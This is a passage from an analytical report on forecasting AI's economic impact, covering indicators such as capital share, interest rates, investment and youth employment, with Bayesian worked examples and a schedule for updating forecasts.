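| Source of dependence | Weakening | Holding |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | States turn temporary waivers into permanent licenses for AI | Regulators end a pilot and restore the old rule |
| Liability | Insurers charge no more for AI that works without human checks | Insurers refuse to cover AI without human checks |
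| Duties of oversight | Lawmakers exempt more systems or postpone the EU's 2027 date again | The duty takes effect and regulators penalize violations |
| Customers' preference | Customers choose AI even when a person costs only slightly more | Customers keep paying much more for a person |
| International agreement | A major economy refuses to join or leaves | Members accept inspections and penalties |

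Approvals can also become formalities while the law stays the same. Suppose doctors change 3 percent of an AI's prescriptions in the first year and 0.1 percent in the third. The AI has probably improved if doctors still spend two minutes on each prescription, but they may have stopped reading if they now spend five seconds. Review rates would be the same in both cases, because doctors approve every prescription. Either way, the rule requiring approval becomes easier to repeal, since its defenders can point to few mistakes that doctors have caught.

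Exempting work from review is stronger evidence than approving it quickly, because exempt work continues without the person. A forecaster should record what share of an industry's output comes from exempt work and whether harm rises after the exemption. An exemption is a reason to lower k. If harm doesn't rise, that is also a reason to raise c, at least for that kind of work.

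## Combining the indicators into a forecast

A forecaster who has judged what AI will be able to do and what people will let it do still has to estimate how much AI will raise growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points a year to growth over the next decade. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, the economy after ten years would be 1 percent larger than without AI's contribution under the lowest forecast, and 13 times as large under the highest.

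The article traces this range to three assumptions, starting with which tasks AI can learn. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to help mainly with "easy" tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. That limits its effect to about 5 percent of output, and Acemoglu forecasts a productivity gain of 0.71 percent over ten years. Anton Korinek treats difficulty as continuous, expects AI to keep learning harder tasks, and has scenarios in which output grows by 18 percent a year. The yearly gap between these figures is more than 200-fold. AI Frontiers puts it at 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's yearly rate.

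Forecasters also disagree about how quickly organizations will adopt AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development expects regulation, liability and inertia to slow adoption, and forecasts about 0.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Goldman Sachs expects organizations to overcome most of these obstacles because adoption is profitable, and forecasts 1.5 points.

The last assumption is whether AI can automate innovation. If it can, research could expand with the supply of computing power instead of the number of researchers, and growth could keep speeding up. Otherwise, AI may raise output once, after which growth returns to its old rate.

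AI Frontiers proposes data to test each assumption: wages by occupation, adoption in regulated industries such as health care, and measures of research output such as patents per dollar spent. According to the article, Acemoglu is right if copywriters' wages fall while nurses and tradespeople stay valuable. But high pay for nurses would show only that AI can't do nursing, not that its effect on growth is small. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay in the jobs AI can't do rises by a third while the economy grows by 15 percent a year.

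None of the three assumptions determines whether growth would depend on people. For example, someone who expects AI to automate innovation may still expect people to build the power stations.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests of whether growth is about to accelerate sharply. The final version appeared in 2021. Nordhaus defines the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which is lower than Davidson's threshold of 30 percent for explosive growth. The 2017 draft gives these results for the United States:

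| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor (σ above 1) | Ambiguous: σ is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but the singularity is about 100 years away |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | Yes, but the singularity is more than 100 years away |
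| Unmeasured gains from computing are speeding up productivity in other industries | No |

The dates come from extending trends in a straight line. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. That share was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, which would bring it to 80 percent around 2100. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, capital's share of business income was 47.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. At the same pace, it would reach 80 percent in about 2096, so almost ten more years of data have hardly changed the projection. But both projections assume a constant pace, so they can't predict the acceleration that the tests are meant to detect.

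Only the test of σ directly addresses whether people are essential, because if σ is above 1, they are not. Nordhaus found the evidence too weak to tell whether σ is above 1. The later estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are all below 1, but they are based on past machines.

The other tests would give similar results in both outcomes. Nordhaus notes that faster productivity growth, the most important prediction, could have other causes. Wage growth doesn't distinguish the outcomes either. In the simulation, where σ is 1.25 and machines improve by 10 percent a year, capital eventually receives nearly all income, but wages are still growing by 200 percent a year by year 80.

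### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of these tests in its Transformation Tracker and added others, for a total of 12 indicators. It dropped σ because timely estimates are hard to maintain, and unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes it regularly. The Lab also dropped the ratio of capital to output, which Nordhaus expected to rise as machines accumulate, because it thinks the ratio would eventually fall as each machine produced more.

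For each indicator, the Lab fits a straight trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, and measures how large and persistent the fluctuations around the trend were. It then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019, as if the trend had stopped in 2010 and only the fluctuations had continued, and compares the past year's average with the simulated range. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence. Readings at or below the 20th percentile count as contradictory, and the rest are neutral.

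These were the ratings on July 1, 2026:

| Subject | Strong | Mild | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | | | Output, total factor productivity, labor productivity |
| Income | Capital share | | Network-adjusted capital share (electronics, and the highest sector) |
| Types of capital | Software and research as a share of private fixed assets | Computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research | |
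| Energy | | Electricity generation | Total energy use |
| Finance | | Ten-year real interest rate | |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated none of the indicators contradictory and saw no decisive evidence of transformation. Its May ratings, in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), had one fewer mild indicator because interest rates were still rated neutral.

A strong rating doesn't mean that AI caused the change. Suppose capital's share of income was 40 percent in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 points a year ever since, for reasons unrelated to AI. By 2026 it is almost 45 percent. If ordinary fluctuations seldom exceed 3 points, the rating is strong even though the trend didn't change when AI arrived. The Lab chose this method because it considers the persistence of an old trend to be evidence too. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI has changed the trend needs to compare the data with the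 earlier trend.

The capital share can also be misleading because of where national accounts record AI income. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, point out that these accounts often treat cloud services as supplies. When a hospital rents AI online, the income shows up in the software industry's profits, even though the hospital uses the AI in place of its own equipment. A few leading AI companies also dominate the investment data, so capital's share could rise because those companies are growing, while most other employers have changed little.

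The tracker defines transformation as growth that capital can drive on its own, which is close to autonomous takeoff. But all of its indicators except the network-adjusted capital shares would also rise during rapid human-dependent growth.

### What investors and companies expect

Financial markets could respond to AI years before output does. In a standard model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is approximately:

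real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth − caution

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, θ measures how quickly they value extra money less as they get richer, and caution is how much uncertainty makes them save. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. If θ is 2, expecting growth of 5 percent a year instead of 2 percent raises the interest rate by 6 percentage points.

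Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that interest rates would rise if people expected AI to make them much richer or feared it would cause extinction, because either belief gives them less reason to save. A forecaster therefore couldn't tell from high rates whether investors expected AI to go well or badly. Rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low at the time, so investors either thought transformative AI was far away or were underestimating it.

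More recent evidence is harder to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the platform Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

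In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors expect faster growth. For example, AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy safe bonds, which would push interest rates down. The data can't show which explanation is right.

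Investment suggests that companies expect large effects from AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. This spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026, about 2.4 percent of US output. They calculate that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the spending planned through 2027 to break even.

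With no further advances, AI would add about 5 percentage points to total US growth by 2030, or roughly 1 point a year over four years. With further advances on the same scale, it could add 58 points, or roughly 12 a year. Wachter and Wachter also find that safe interest rates would rise by only about half a point, even with expected long-term growth of around 7 percent a year, because uncertainty about the outcome leads people to save more as a precaution. Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against rapid growth than the simple model implies.

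The calculation assumes that the companies are right on average. Telecommunications companies invested about 1.5 percent of US output at their peak in the late 1990s, and many of them later failed. A company may also invest to take customers from its rivals, which could raise its profits without much effect on total output.

Interest rates and investment provide evidence about the size of the effects that investors and companies expect from AI, but almost none about whether AI will keep depending on people. For example, a data center can be equally profitable whether technicians or robots replace its broken chips.

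### What each indicator can distinguish

Indicators also change at different times. In the Federal Reserve staff note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) expect AI to become more capable and cheaper first, then investment and adoption to rise, and only later productivity and employment to change. In July they judged that the US economy was still building up its AI capacity, with no broad displacement of workers. A widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI would be one sign that this buildup phase was ending.

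Young workers may be an early exception. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment at 25,000 firms. Since the release of ChatGPT, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment has grown in both, by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2 percent in the least exposed. The decline among young workers is linked to how much people use AI to automate the work, but not to how much they use it for help.

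The fall in junior hiring may show AI replacing people, though the Lab cites one study that attributes the fall to remote work and a Danish study that found no link between it and whether employers encouraged AI use. Even if AI is the cause, a firm that stops hiring junior programmers may depend more on its senior ones.

The table compares these indicators with the measures of dependence from earlier sections.

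| Indicator | What it helps distinguish | When it moves | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | Large expected effects from small ones | Years before output | Companies may overinvest, and the totals include ordinary equipment |
| Long-term real interest rates | Large expected effects from small ones | Possibly years before output | Fear of extinction raises them and uncertainty lowers them |
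| Share of firms using AI | Some effect from none | Before productivity | It counts occasional and constant use alike |
| Young workers' employment in exposed jobs | AI replacing workers from AI assisting them | Early | Remote work and weak hiring can look the same |
| Productivity growth | Large effects from small ones | Late | It can rise for other reasons, or dip while firms reorganize |
| Labor share | Large effects from small ones | Late | Taxes, profits and accounting rules change it |
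| Pay and employment in jobs AI can't do | Dependent growth from takeoff, weakly | During rapid growth | Construction booms and retraining change pay |
| Network-adjusted capital share of AI hardware | Dependent growth from takeoff | As factories automate, but data arrive late | A few essential specialists barely affect it |
| AI research progress without staff | Research that needs people from research that doesn't | Possibly before output | Hardware may still need people |
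| Chip production without staff | Physical work that needs people from work that doesn't | Probably after AI research | One factory may not be typical |

Most indicators that governments publish regularly are in the upper part of the table, while those that separate human-dependent growth from takeoff are in the lower part. Someone who follows only official statistics could become very confident that AI's effects are large without learning much about whether people remain essential.

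### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should change a forecast. The forecaster multiplies each outcome's probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that outcome is going to happen, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster considers three outcomes for 2035, which are modest effects (growth near its historical rate), human-dependent growth, and autonomous takeoff. The forecaster starts with a 15 percent probability of takeoff, slightly above the base rates of 3 to 11 percent from earlier technologies and AI research. Growth then reaches 6 percent while the labor share falls. Later, an AI company removes people from its research for a year, and its progress does not slow.

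| | Modest effects | Human-dependent growth | Autonomous takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Chance of 6 percent growth and a falling labor share | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| New probability | 5% | 67% | 29% |
| Chance that research loses nothing without people | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| New probability | 1% | 28% | 71% |

The growth figures nearly rule out modest effects. They almost double the probabilities of both takeoff and human-dependent growth, so human-dependent growth remains 2.3 times as likely as takeoff. The figures therefore don't help the forecaster tell which of the two kinds of growth is under way.

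The research trial's result puts takeoff ahead of human-dependent growth because it is six times as likely under takeoff. The chance of that result under human-dependent growth is 10 percent rather than zero because people could remain essential in mines and chip factories after they were no longer needed for AI research. The chance under takeoff is only 60 percent because the trial might happen before AI is ready.

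If the trial had instead shown that research slowed without people, the probabilities would have become 6, 79 and 15 percent. The chance of takeoff would then have returned to its starting value, even with growth at three times its usual rate.

The starting probabilities still affect the forecast after both observations. Someone who began with 50 percent for modest effects, 45 percent for human-dependent growth and 5 percent for takeoff would end with about 2, 59 and 39 percent, respectively. They would need another strong observation, such as a chip factory running without people, to consider takeoff the most likely outcome.

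### Errors in combining evidence

Counting related indicators separately makes a forecaster too confident. Suppose the forecaster in the example sees that labor productivity has also jumped and applies the likelihoods of 2, 40 and 40 percent again. The probability of modest effects drops from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent, even though an economy growing by 6 percent would almost certainly have high productivity growth. For each new indicator, the forecaster should estimate how likely it is given the evidence already counted.

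It would be the same mistake to treat the 12 Stanford indicators as independent. If they were unrelated and nothing had changed, six or more would be rated mild or strong only about 2 percent of the time. But two of the six that received those ratings involve software's place in the capital stock, so one rise in software spending could affect both. The three measures of growth, all rated neutral, are also closely related, so they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence against transformation.

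Slow statistics can also be falsely reassuring. The tracker uses one-year averages, so if growth jumped from 2 to 6 percent at the start of January, the average would be only 3 percent at the end of March. Ordinary growth in 2026 is also likely under all three outcomes in the example. If the chance of ordinary growth was 95 percent with modest effects and 85 percent with each of the other two outcomes, seeing it would lower the probability of takeoff only from 15 to 14 percent.

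The absence of a takeoff is also weak evidence that dependence will last. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of a takeoff in the next 20 years, with every year equally likely. After four years without one, the probability of a takeoff in the remaining 16 years is 44 percent. That is a reason to lower the forecast a little each year without a takeoff, but not to conclude that people will always be needed.

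The opposite error is to choose a threshold after seeing the data. With 12 unrelated indicators and no real change, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will reach the 95th percentile, so someone who looks for a striking result afterward will often find one.

Experts can read the same economy differently when they use different thresholds. In February, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He took this as a sign that the economy was beginning to benefit from its investment in AI, Fortune (2026) reports. In July, the lab's own tracker still rated labor productivity growth as neutral. The tracker is the safer guide because its rules are fixed. But the lab began publishing those rules in 2026, after most of the data had come in, so they mainly protect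 against bias in later readings.

### A schedule for updating

A forecaster can avoid some of these errors by deciding in advance when to look at each kind of evidence and which probabilities it may change.

| When | What to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The definitions of the three outcomes, the thresholds and the likelihoods | Write them down before the year's data arrive |
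| Every quarter | Growth, productivity, the labor share and AI investment | The probability of large effects, but not the split between dependent growth and takeoff |
| Every six months | Tests of AI research without people, and pay and employment in jobs AI can't do | The split between dependent growth and takeoff |
| Every January | Human work in the AI supply chain, and laws that require people | The chances that AI can do all essential work and that people stay essential by choice |
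| Within a week | A trial without research staff, a chip factory running without people, or the repeal of a major legal requirement | Whichever probabilities the event affects |

At the January review, the forecaster should also score any questions that have resolved and revise the likelihoods for the coming year. If a new measure becomes available between reviews, the forecaster should set its threshold before looking at the first reading.

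Statisticians revise quarterly figures, so forecasters should revisit the updates they based on them. Suppose the first estimate of growth is 6 percent and the forecaster raises the probability of takeoff from 15 to 29 percent. Three months later, statisticians revise the figure to 3.5 percent. The forecaster should go back to 15 percent and apply the likelihoods for growth of 3.5 percent, instead of treating the revision as separate evidence and adjusting from 29 percent.
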